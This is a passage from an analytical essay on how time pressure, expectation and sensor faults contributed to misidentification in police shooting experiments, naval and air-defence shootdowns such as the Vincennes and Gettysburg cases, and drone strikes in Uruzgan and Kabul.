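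When the cannon was in use, the officers' rate of wrongful shots rose from 11.8 to 18.3 per cent, an increase of 55 per cent (not "nearly doubling", as Li and Cui describe it). Their gaze hardly changed, and they found the relevant parts of the scene as quickly and looked at them for as long. But they fired the wrongful shots sooner, after about 380 milliseconds compared with 461 for correct shots, and seem to have started shooting before they had finished checking. The drift diffusion model also produces quick mistakes like these when a person starts close to "shoot". A follow-up in 2015 found almost the same increase in wrongful shots, from 9.7 to 16.5 per cent.

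This is the best evidence in the review that fear affects officers' willingness to shoot rather than their perception. It is not conclusive, because a frightened officer can look at a hand for just as long and take in less. Li and Cui are also inconsistent about the cause. They first attribute the wrongful shots to expecting a threat and say the officers did not lack visual information, but later say that biased decisions mostly come from taking in too little of it or misinterpreting it.

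Looking in the wrong place can cause wrongful shots. In a 2012 Canadian experiment covered by the same review, 13 rookies shot the man in 61.5 per cent of the scenes where he was holding a phone, against 18.2 per cent for 11 elite officers. In most trials, the rookies glanced down at their own weapon just before firing, when they should have been looking at the man's hand. But the experiment compared levels of experience rather than levels of fear.

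Together, these results suggest that the effects of stress and haste depend on how clearly people can see the object. When the view is good, deadlines and fear mainly affect how people act on what they have seen. A deadline makes them press the wrong button, sometimes realising it at once, and fear makes them shoot sooner and, if it is strong enough, more often. When the view is poor, people are more likely to be wrong about what is in front of them, and time to correct a slip will not help with that. No experiment tested all these conditions in combination, so this interpretation draws on separate studies and could be wrong about how the effects combine.

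The evidence is also limited. All 15 studies in the review come from Europe or North America, one had only seven participants, and some used students or police cadets.

Many frequently quoted figures on stress and shooting measure aim rather than identification. *Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision* (Ibrahim, Wittig and Herzberg, 2026) cites New York police hit rates of 30 per cent when nobody was shooting back and 18 per cent when officers were under attack. It also cites a meta-analysis in which pressure cut shooting accuracy by 14.8 per cent but only slightly increased decision errors. These accuracy figures cannot be used to estimate how often frightened people pick the wrong target, because an officer who shoots at an armed attacker and misses has still identified him correctly.

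### Narrowed attention and lost time

Fear can reduce what people see by making them blink more or turn away. In a 2010 pilot study that Li and Cui summarise, seven officers facing the pellet cannon blinked three times as often as before, and their eyes were closed for 2.6 per cent of the task instead of 0.7 per cent. That is still a small share of the time, but a gun can appear during a blink. The officers also tended to turn their backs on their opponent while reloading.

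A broader idea is that anxious people attend less to what their task requires and more to whatever stands out, such as a weapon. In a 2016 Dutch study in the same review, ordinary officers looked at a suspect's gun for about half a second at a time, while members of an arrest team looked at it for about a third of a second and spent longer taking aim. The arrest team also hit their target more often under stress. An officer who keeps looking at the gun may miss a bystander or another suspect, though the experimenters measured aim, not whether officers noticed other people.

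A deadline alone may be enough to narrow attention. Correll and colleagues told their 40 students to pay attention to the men's faces because there would be a memory test. Although nobody had frightened them, the students later did no better than chance at telling the faces they had seen from new ones. But the study had no unhurried group for comparison, so 80 brief glimpses may simply be hard to remember.

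Police officers who have been in shootings often describe tunnel vision, muffled sounds and a feeling that time slowed down. These accounts are common enough to take seriously as descriptions of what a shooting feels like, but they are weak evidence of what an officer could see. Officers give them afterwards, often knowing how the shooting ended, and no one can test their peripheral vision at the moment they fire.

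Memory for such events can also be badly wrong, as Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues (2021) found in *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*. They studied 24 people on a military close-combat course who fired painful but non-lethal rounds at each other. The exercise lasted 28 minutes on average, including about five minutes of shooting, with briefings and reloading in between. Straight afterwards, the trainees underestimated its length by about 13 minutes, and a week later by nearly 17. They were hit 69 times on average but underestimated this number by 43. However, their first estimates of how many rounds they had fired were about right on average.

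Trainees whose cortisol rose more tended to underestimate the exercise's length by more overall, which suggests that stress contributed to the error. Those who had been more likely to shoot an unarmed role-player in a test before the course also made worse estimates during it. Both links are tentative because the study had only 24 trainees. It also cannot separate the effect of fear from that of mental workload, because the trainees were frightened, in pain and busy at the same time, and they made no estimates of a calm exercise for comparison. The results do not confirm the slow-motion effect that police describe, which might be expected to make trainees overestimate the exercise's length.

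### From a button to a control room

James, James and Vila (2016), in *The Reverse Racism Effect*, object that pressing "shoot" or "don't shoot" in response to pictures reveals little about how officers behave in the field. They tested police and civilians in much more realistic simulations for that reason. The tasks' short duration is at least true to some police encounters, since an attack on an officer can come without any warning, as Heusler and Sutter (2022) point out in *Shoot or Don’t Shoot?*

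The slips that Payne and his co-authors studied should be the easiest for an air-defence crew to avoid. Students corrected them as soon as they had a second chance, and an attack that requires a report, an order and a launch gives the crew several chances. A military accident is therefore unlikely to consist of someone recognising an airliner but launching a missile at it through a failure of muscular control.

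Readiness to shoot is more likely to carry over from experiments to combat, because the expectations and fears behind it last longer than a second. Cantelon's soldiers had no fixed deadline and still fired sooner when a mistake would hurt. A crew that believes it is under attack has a much stronger reason to act early, but also more time to reconsider.

People may keep misreading an unclear image for as long as it stays unclear. Payne and colleagues predicted that people with an ambiguous view and plenty of time would make only errors of interpretation, but they knew of no experiment that had tested this. A drone crew watching a blurred figure for five minutes is in that position, as is a radar operator with an unidentified track. The students gave near-perfect second answers about sharp photographs, so their results don't show whether such a crew would correct itself.

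The experiments offer the least evidence about mental load. None of those described here varied it separately from fear and deadlines, although officers facing the pellet cannon reported a heavier mental workload as well as more anxiety. The closest evidence is an indirect finding, cited by Payne and his co-authors, that people with a smaller working memory (the capacity for holding information in mind while using it) had less control over their answers in the gun-and-tool task. If a small working memory reduces control, occupying an ordinary one with radio calls and several screens might reduce it too.

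A crew's equipment and colleagues could also change the result. Clocks and recordings ought to limit the kind of mistake about elapsed time that the close-combat trainees made. Colleagues might notice an error or pass it on as fact, whereas the participants in these shooting tasks had to decide alone.

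## What went wrong in engagements decided within minutes?

Laboratory experiments cannot reproduce what an air-defence crew faces when it believes it is about to die, but after an accident investigators can sometimes compare sensor recordings with what the crew reported. One of the most detailed such comparisons concerns the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988.

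### Seven minutes aboard the *Vincennes*

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings, with comments from his superiors General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

The crew had reasons to expect an air attack. An Iraqi jet had hit the US frigate *Stark* by mistake the year before. Iran had just moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both its military and airlines, and there were intelligence warnings of an attack over the 4 July weekend. US ships were also under standing orders to label all aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". In terms of the drift diffusion model, the crew's expectations and these orders moved their starting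 point closer to "hostile".

When the airliner took off, the *Vincennes* was already firing at Iranian gunboats. One of its guns jammed, and the ship turned so hard to keep the other pointed at the boats that books and loose equipment fell off desks in the control room.

| Time (GMT) | What the ship's systems recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet | Began tracking it |
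| 06:50 | 34 miles, about 6,200 feet | Reported it as an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Held fire and kept issuing warnings |
| 06:53 | 15 miles, over 11,000 feet | Began reporting to the captain that it was losing height |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, about 12,400 feet | Captain turned the firing key |

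The F-14 label came largely from a misattributed transponder reply. Transponders answer a warship's query in one of several modes. Only military aircraft use Mode II, while both airliners and military aircraft use Mode III. The airliner sent the same Mode III code throughout its flight, but the identification supervisor briefly saw a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, and his equipment kept querying the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the Mode II reply, because the atmosphere was carrying radio signals unusually far that day.

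Another operator, the tactical information coordinator, queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply, but he still believed it was an F-14. One officer told the captain that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain acknowledged this. Nobody else in the control room disputed the F-14 label. US ships broadcast nine warnings, four of them on the civilian distress frequency, and the captain took the lack of an answer as a sign of hostility. Fogarty thought the airline pilot had probably not been listening to that frequency, because he was busy with the climb and air traffic control.

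Shortly before the captain decided to fire, the coordinator began telling him that the aircraft was descending. He repeated this whenever the voice circuit was free, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. But the recordings show that the airliner climbed steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. The captain's senior air-defence adviser could have seen the true altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed the report on without checking. He said later that he "had no reason to doubt" the operators.

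The captain, Will Rogers, was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on what others told him. Fogarty estimated that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. Crist thought Rogers really had less than a minute to choose.

### Why did a climbing aircraft seem to dive?

Fogarty asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain why the crew's reports differed from the recordings. They suggested scenario fulfilment, which means interpreting new data as signs of an expected event, even when the data contradict it. Fogarty concluded that "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. He thought the coordinator had unconsciously made the evidence fit an attack by an F-14.

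He also offered the simpler explanation that the coordinator may have read out only the aircraft's distance, which listeners took for its altitude, or may have confused the two figures on his display. The distance was falling by five or six miles a minute, so someone who heard "eleven", "ten", "nine" could easily have imagined a dive. Either explanation fits the recordings, and Crowe complained that the inquiry had never satisfactorily settled the matter.

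Three other crew members supported the coordinator, but Crowe doubted that they had all reached the same conclusion independently. Memory was also unreliable. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. Fogarty matched this to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when it was falling into the sea.

Scenario fulfilment, like the warnings in Johnson and his colleagues' shooting experiment, seems to change how people weigh evidence, so waiting helps less. Rogers had planned to fire at the 20-mile mark but held off for over a minute after the aircraft passed it, and Fogarty praised him for waiting. But most of the new information that reached him was false and made an attack seem more likely.

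The two reviewers disagreed about how much the false report of a dive mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft was heading straight for him and ignoring warnings, and it could have attacked even from 13,000 feet. If Crowe was right, correcting the altitude report alone would probably not have saved the airliner. The crew would also have needed a different rule for unidentified aircraft.

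The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, provides a rough comparison. Its crew saw the same aircraft climbing, and at least one of them took it for an airliner carrying pilgrims. Another officer decided that it was no threat to the *Sides* and turned to other things. They had about the same few minutes to judge the aircraft as the crew of the *Vincennes*, but they were not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading for them.

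### Did Aegis recognise the airliner?

People, not Aegis, the ship's computerised radar and weapons system, labelled the aircraft an F-14. Aegis accurately recorded its position, altitude, speed and Mode III code, but Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify an aircraft's type. The radar operators could not even tell how big the aircraft was. The U.S. Department of Defense report does not support a later version of the story, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew overruled it.

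The claim may have come from Fogarty's opinion that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. That opinion is reasonable, since the data showed neither a dive nor a Mode II code. But a climbing aircraft with a Mode III code could still have been a fighter.

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from early leaks that the inquiry blamed the operators rather than Aegis. Blaming only the operators is a little too simple, because the large screens that the captain and his advisers used could not show altitude as it changed. Crowe recommended better displays. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon also promised psychological testing for operators but disciplined nobody.

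Fogarty found no negligence on the ship, and both he and Crowe held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Fogarty worked for Central Command, which was responsible for US forces in the Gulf, so his reconstruction of the altitude and transponder data is stronger evidence than his conclusions about blame.

### Returning jets taken for cruise missiles

The cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy jet in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, after a night of fighting with Houthi forces in Yemen. Its crew mistook two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired two missiles at them. The first missile destroyed one jet after its aviators had ejected, and the second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The *Gettysburg* also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

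The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025, with many of the conclusions blacked out. Marine Corps Times describes how the mistake developed over several hours. The strike group had not sent its air-defence plan to everyone involved. The Houthis responded to that evening's US air strikes sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors with concerns. When the jets later returned to the carrier, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on the cruiser came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed.

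The ship's equipment should have exposed this mistake. Ships and jets share their positions over a data network called Link 16, and transponders provide a second check. But Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks and had failed for about three hours that evening, and the strike group had left a series of faults in the transponder equipment largely unaddressed. The cruiser's system showed the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly". Investigators blamed the "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working. Anyone who trusted the equipment would be suspicious of a jet that wasn't marked as friendly, even though the faults could explain the missing label.

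The *Vincennes* crew had accurate altitude data but misreported it. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that investigators found the *Gettysburg* crew had relied too much on the ship's technology. A general instruction to trust the technology more would have helped the first crew and harmed the second. Experiments on automation bias test this kind of reliance more directly.

According to Fabey, in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea*, the strike group had spent several hours that night defending itself against cruise missiles and drones. Investigators accepted that physical and psychological factors may have made it harder for the sailors to follow events. However, Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes their finding that sailors across the group "possessed sufficient information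 and the time required to prevent the incident". They called Hodges' decision "neither reasonable nor prudent".

The investigators also criticised the sailors for not providing "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake. Hodges had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him understand it again. A lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly markings on what others had called a cruise missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But the staff's battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

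Task & Purpose also reports a finding that the strike group's admiral should have stopped the *Gettysburg* from firing at the second jet. That standard was hard to meet because both missiles left the ship between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT, giving him only moments at most to realise what had happened and intervene. A challenge before the first launch was much more likely to work.

The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup and a lack of cohesion across the group, and does not list haste as a cause. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser *Gettysburg* had been apart from the *Truman* for nearly 60 per cent of its time under way, and had returned to the Red Sea only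 three days before the accident. One strike group official told investigators that he would have liked the ships to train together for longer than two days. The fleet's commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, admitted that he had failed to recognise how much risk had built up.

The two verdicts are a poor measure of how much haste mattered in each case. The Navy excused Rogers, whose missiles killed 290 people, partly because he had so little time, but it relieved Hodges of command although nobody died. The difference may be explained by known equipment faults and missed warnings, by a change in the Navy's attitude to such accidents over 36 years, or by the Navy's loss of one of its own jets in Hodges's case.

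### The Patriot shootdowns and Flight 752

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because it was descending towards the battery on a path similar to such a missile's. The aircraft did not respond to the battery's transponder query, probably because its own equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the battery's crew had no wider picture of the air traffic around them.

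In March 2003, a US Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado that their system had classified as an anti-radiation missile. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British board of inquiry found that they had trained to react quickly and trust the system. It also found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change.

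Ten days later, another Patriot unit killed a US Navy pilot over Iraq after mistaking his F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile engaged, even a very low false-alarm rate could endanger more friendly aircraft than there were missiles to engage.

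An Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 soon after it left Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation, but it had not closed its airspace. Iranian investigators said that the unit had moved and then failed to realign its radar, which was off by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from Tehran but therefore appeared to be approaching it. Within about a minute, the operator took it for a cruise missile, tried to report it but could not get the message through, and fired without permission.

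A Canadian government team found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, but it complained that Iran had provided little proof of its explanation. The team blamed senior Iranian officials for leaving the airspace open and for poor command and control. The misaligned radar is a plausible explanation, but it comes from Iran, whose forces fired the missiles.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during its war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Public information about the cause is still preliminary.

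Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed sources who suspected that at least one Kuwaiti fighter, rather than a missile battery on the ground, had shot down the F-15Es. Kuwaiti forces were on edge because a drone attack had killed six US soldiers in Kuwait the day before. A former US fighter pilot told the magazine that the mistake was "perplexing". He said a pilot who gets no friendly transponder reply should go and look at the other aircraft, and that an aircraft flying with its transponder off is not necessarily hostile. It is unclear whether the F-15Es' transponders were on.

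In June, Iranian state television broadcast an interview with three men who said they had bombed a US base in Kuwait from two low-flying jets and caused the confusion. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) treats this as a claim and adds that nobody has corroborated reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter shot down all three F-15Es. The timing is also uncertain, because the men placed their raid on the second day of the war, but the shootdown happened at about 7 a.m. on the third day in Kuwait, when it was still the second day in Washington.

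*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that, by September, Congressional Research Service data listed all three F-15E losses as friendly fire. That classification does not show what the Kuwaiti pilot or pilots saw, or how long they had to decide.

First accounts of such incidents can be badly wrong. After the *Vincennes* shootdown, Crowe announced that the airliner had been diving outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later contrasted this with Fogarty's findings that it was climbing inside the corridor. Similar caution applies to early accounts of a US F-16 whose pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. In a preliminary assessment, Central Command attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. Xinhua (2026) reported that the phrase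 is the Pentagon's new official term for friendly fire. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet directly.

### What a shortage of time explains

| Case | Time to decide | What the sensors showed | What the crew believed | What investigators blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Under 4 minutes for the captain | A climbing aircraft with a Mode III code | A diving F-14 | Stress, lack of time and misread data; also Iran |
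| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | A descending aircraft with no transponder reply | An anti-radiation missile | Software criteria, training, missing communications and a probable transponder fault |
| Flight 752, 2020 | About 1 minute | An aircraft on a false bearing | A cruise missile | Iran: misaligned radar and unauthorised firing. Canada: open airspace and poor command |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Enough, according to investigators | Two "unknown" aircraft | Cruise missiles | The captain's decision, lack of challenge, poor training and faulty equipment |
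| Kuwait F-15Es, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Presumably enemy aircraft | Preliminary: a Kuwaiti fighter suspected |

In the first four cases, something other than haste contributed to the wrong identification. A stray transponder reply suggested an F-14, a radar pointed the wrong way, and friendly jets appeared as "unknown". Recent attacks or warnings made the hostile explanation easier to believe. Lack of time mainly helps explain why nobody corrected the mistake before someone fired.

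The Tornado case is the best evidence that more time could have helped, because the inquiry found that a delay would probably have changed the software's classification. The operator who shot down Flight 752 might have reached his superiors if he had kept trying. On the *Vincennes*, Rogers could not have checked every report himself while fighting the gunboats, but his adviser only needed to glance at a console. The adviser would have been more likely to look if he had had more time, but he was already convinced and might have repeated the mistake instead.

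The *Gettysburg* case suggests that haste alone does not explain mistaken engagements. If the investigators were right, the strike group had enough time and still failed to use what it knew. Better communication over the preceding hours would probably have helped more than an extra minute before the launch. But investigators who already know what the target was can easily overestimate how quickly a tired crew should have identified it.

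Misidentification can also cause haste. A crew that recognises an airliner or a returning jet has no deadline, but a crew that believes a missile is coming has to act before it arrives. The *Vincennes* crew mistook the aircraft for an F-14, which might attack from ten miles, so they thought they needed to fire before it got much closer than that. In these cases, the first mistake therefore caused part of the time pressure, which then made the mistake harder to correct.

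The investigations cannot measure how much each cause contributed, because no one can repeat an engagement with one cause removed, such as the *Vincennes* shootdown without the gunboats. They do show how the causes can combine. A fault or an alert can suggest that a target is hostile when it is not. Operators then believe they must decide before it attacks, which leaves them less time to discover the fault.

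### The decisions nobody investigates

Officials seldom investigate a crew that identifies an aircraft correctly in two minutes, so it is hard to tell from accidents alone whether haste causes errors. Suppose crews misidentify one aircraft in a thousand whether or not they are in a hurry, and 95 per cent of their decisions are hurried. About 95 per cent of the accidents would then involve haste, even though haste made no difference.

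Crews must have made many correct decisions. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf area in 1988, and US warships let nearly all of them pass. The day before the *Vincennes* fired, another US ship, the *Halsey*, warned away a potentially threatening Iranian F-14. Marine Corps Times reports that Houthi forces had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times before the *Gettysburg* accident, and crews presumably made many of their defensive decisions quickly and correctly.

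The crew of the *Stark* made the opposite mistake in 1987. They did not fire at the Iraqi jet that attacked them, and 37 sailors died. In response, the Navy made it clearer that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. That change may have saved other ships, but it also made a mistake like the one on the *Vincennes* more likely.

A fair test would compare accidents with correct decisions that crews made under similar conditions. Some of the records exist, such as the analysis in Fogarty's exhibits of challenges that ships issued to aircraft during the month before the shootdown. The *Gettysburg* crew's decision not to attack the third Super Hornet they had targeted would also be a useful comparison, because they made it on the same night with the same faulty equipment.

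## Do drone crews identify people better when they watch for hours?

The crews that shot down airliners and friendly jets had minutes to decide, and most of them believed they were under attack. A drone crew is in no danger and can follow a car for most of a day. If haste were the main cause of misidentification, drone crews would rarely attack the wrong people. Commanders have praised drones for this reason. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, published on Geographical Imaginations by the geographer Derek Gregory, quotes the head of a US drone wing: "Time is not our enemy. We own time."

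US drone crews have nevertheless watched civilians for hours and then helped kill them. The records of two such strikes, in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province in 2010 and in Kabul in 2021, are detailed enough to distinguish the time people spent watching from the time they spent deciding who they were watching.

### Almost four hours over Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, US special forces and Afghan troops landed near the village of Khod to look for a bomb factory. They intercepted radio messages suggesting that Taliban fighters were gathering to attack them. A few miles to the north, the crew of an AC-130 gunship spotted vehicles heading towards the village. According to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, the passengers were shopkeepers, students, people with medical appointments and families visiting relatives. They were travelling together because the road ran through Taliban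 country.

In *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, Holder (2021) analysed the transcript of what the Americans said that morning. At 4:55, a minute after the gunship reported the vehicles, the air controller with the troops called them "bad" and added, "we're gonna have to work on trying to get enough to engage". The only connection between the vehicles and the radio messages was that they were in the same area. By 5:14, the controller had told the gunship that the ground commander intended to destroy the vehicles and everyone in them.

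A Predator drone, flown from Nevada, had begun following the vehicles a few minutes earlier. Its crew had overheard the discussion, and the pilot mentioned "definite tactical movement" in the first report. The crew had more than three and a half hours to watch the convoy, but other people had decided it was hostile before the crew pointed the drone's camera at it. The crew's task was to find weapons, because the commander needed positive identification before he could attack.

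The crew found hardly any weapons and explained away the lack of them. When the infrared camera showed cold patches on the men's chests, the pilot said that Afghans had started hiding weapons in their clothes. When the passengers stopped to pray at dawn, the crew took it as a sign that they were Taliban. The crew and a team of image analysts in Florida eventually reported three rifles, but nobody in the convoy was armed.

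At 5:37, the analysts also reported at least one child near a vehicle, and the drone's camera operator swore and asked where. The pilot told the controller about "possible children", although the analysts had not said "possible". Two hours later, the controller asked whether these were teenagers or toddlers. Within two minutes, the crew settled on "adolescents", the analysts agreed, and the controller replied that a 12-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. At about the same time, he announced that the commander had positive identification, based on the weapons, the apparent age and sex of the passengers, and the intercepted messages.

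By then, the convoy had been driving away from the troops for about an hour. Its drive south had looked like an attack, and the controller and the drone crew suspected that it was now driving west to circle round and attack from another side. An investigator later asked the controller whether the convoy could have done anything to avoid the strike. He answered, "travelled north", so only turning back would have counted as evidence of innocence.

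At 8:46, two US helicopters attacked and destroyed all three vehicles. The survivors tried to surrender. Within six minutes, someone watching reported women in the wreckage, and within 25 minutes someone reported children. US investigators counted 15 or 16 dead, while elders from the victims' villages counted 23.

The women were easier to see after the strike, when the survivors were standing in the open in full daylight, in brightly coloured clothes. But the crew may have had a chance to see them earlier. One of the women later said that men and women had both got out to pray at about 6:15, in view of the drone, and at 7:38 the crew was still reporting that there were no females.

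### Who had doubts, and when

Holder argues that the Americans were so intent on meeting the requirements for a lawful strike that they never considered whether the passengers might be civilians. This fairly describes the transcript, but the transcript covers only the Nevada crew's conversation and radio traffic. Gregory also used the army inquiry led by Major General Timothy McHale, which interviewed people at other bases, some of whom had reached different conclusions from the same video.

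At 7:10, the lead analyst in Florida decided that the vehicles were leaving the area, because they had passed every road back to the troops. She typed this to the drone crew twice. The crew's intelligence coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell, and nobody passed her assessment on to the controller. The pilot later told investigators that he had made "the most conservative call", meaning the one safest for the soldiers on the ground.

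A military lawyer arrived at the special forces headquarters in Kandahar shortly after eight, watched the video and saw no sign of hostile intent. Staff there then agreed to send other helicopters to stop the vehicles and search them. An officer on duty told McHale that they would have prevented the strike if they had known about it. The ground commander insisted that he had told them between 8:20 and 8:30, but the log, which might have shown whether he had, stopped at 6:50.

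The extra hours had therefore produced good reasons for doubt, but these did not reach the man making the decision. At 7:44, his controller reported intercepted messages telling Taliban fighters to assemble. He also heard from outposts that women and children were leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign of an imminent attack. He concluded that the convoy was about to complete an encirclement.

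| Who was asked | How soon the convoy could have reached the troops |
|---|---|
| Ground commander | 15 to 20 minutes |
| Officer arranging air support in Kandahar | 35 to 45 minutes |
| Leader of the helicopter team | At least a couple of hours |

Geographical Imaginations collected these estimates, which were all given afterwards. They differ so widely partly because people disagreed about where the vehicles were going. Investigators put the vehicles about 5.5 kilometres from the village when the gunship's crew first saw them and about 15 kilometres away when the helicopters attacked, but a colonel at a higher headquarters, who telephoned Kandahar at 8:20 to press for a strike, thought they were still closing in on it.

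U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) credits the commander with letting the situation develop for several hours. It blames the drone crew for inaccurate reports and command posts for failing to analyse what was happening. It also says the crew "ignored or downplayed" information suggesting that the convoy was not an attacking force. Four officers received reprimands and two received milder admonishments.

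It is less clear how far the drone crew caused the mistake. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* reports that one of McHale's investigators found 19 passages in the transcript where the crew seemed eager to confirm a target, and 13 where it altered the analysts' assessments. The crew's commanding officer replied that the controller had been leaning towards a strike before the drone arrived, and the times in the transcript support him. But the crew was the commander's main source of information about the convoy, and it could have weakened his belief by passing on the analysts' doubts.

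### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 US troops and more than 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. On 29 August, a US strike cell in Qatar was looking for a second attack. *Above the law* (Krebs, 2023) examines the parts of the military's investigation that the *New York Times* obtained through a lawsuit. According to intelligence reports, the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla and a motorcycle. That morning, drone operators saw a white Corolla at a compound they associated with Islamic State, and three or four drones followed it for about eight hours.

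The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer who worked for an aid organisation. Analysts described his route through the city as "erratic" and thought he was driving evasively. They saw men carefully loading containers of water and judged that the containers held explosives. A motorcycle that was nearby at one point seemed to match the warning. When Ahmadi parked in a courtyard and someone shut the gate, the analysts thought he had reached the place where the attack would start. The missile killed him and nine other people, seven of them children.

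Each observation fitted the warning, but most would also have fitted an ordinary working day. White Corollas are common. If, to use invented numbers, Kabul had 1,000 of them and one carried a bomb, a car identified only by model and colour would have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the right one. The visit to the suspected compound raised that chance by an unknown amount. Krebs found no record that anyone had tried to check the number plate or find out the driver's name. Doing so might have revealed more than watching the car for several more hours.

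Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and interviewed 29 people. He found no violation of the law and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", as Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes him. He did not think the strike cell, which had to decide within hours, had plenty of time. "I had the luxury of time to review that data over weeks", he says in Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. He also warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from one carried out so quickly and under such a threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* doubts that the case was exceptional, because it raises questions about the methods behind drone strikes in general.

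Eight hours is short compared with the days or weeks drone crews sometimes spend watching a house. The strike cell misidentified Ahmadi early and then had most of a working day to discover the error, but it had far less time to notice the children. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that evidence of children at the site appeared two minutes before the launch. Trees and an overhanging roof hid part of the courtyard, and one analyst who noticed movement from the house told investigators that there had been no time to react. A few more minutes of watching might have saved the children even if the strike cell had still misidentified Ahmadi.

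The cell also had a reason to wait that did not come from the video. After a commander approved the strike, a report arrived that the attackers had postponed their attack until the next day. If the report was true, the deadline no longer applied. According to Krebs, the people involved disregarded the report because they did not want to lose sight of the car.

### What a drone's camera leaves out

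A drone's camera covers a small part of the ground at a time, and zooming in narrows the view further. The analysts' supervisor in Florida doubled the number of people watching the Uruzgan convoy, but they all saw the same narrow picture. In the dark, crews depend on infrared, which shows differences in heat but not colour. The Lieber Institute's *Through the Drone Looking Glass* points out that this is one reason the crew of a US gunship did not recognise a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz in 2015. They could not see the red of its markings, and they killed 42 people. Drone video also usually has no sound, so a crew cannot hear what language people are speaking or whether they are arguing or joking.

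People's height and age are hard to judge from above. On 16 July 2014, Israeli drone operators killed four boys of the Bakr family, aged 10 and 11, in Gaza. The operators had seen several figures run into a compound at the harbour where intelligence had led them to expect Hamas fighters, and where Israeli forces had bombed a container the day before. They fired as soon as the figures entered, killing one boy, and then fired at the others as they fled along the public beach.

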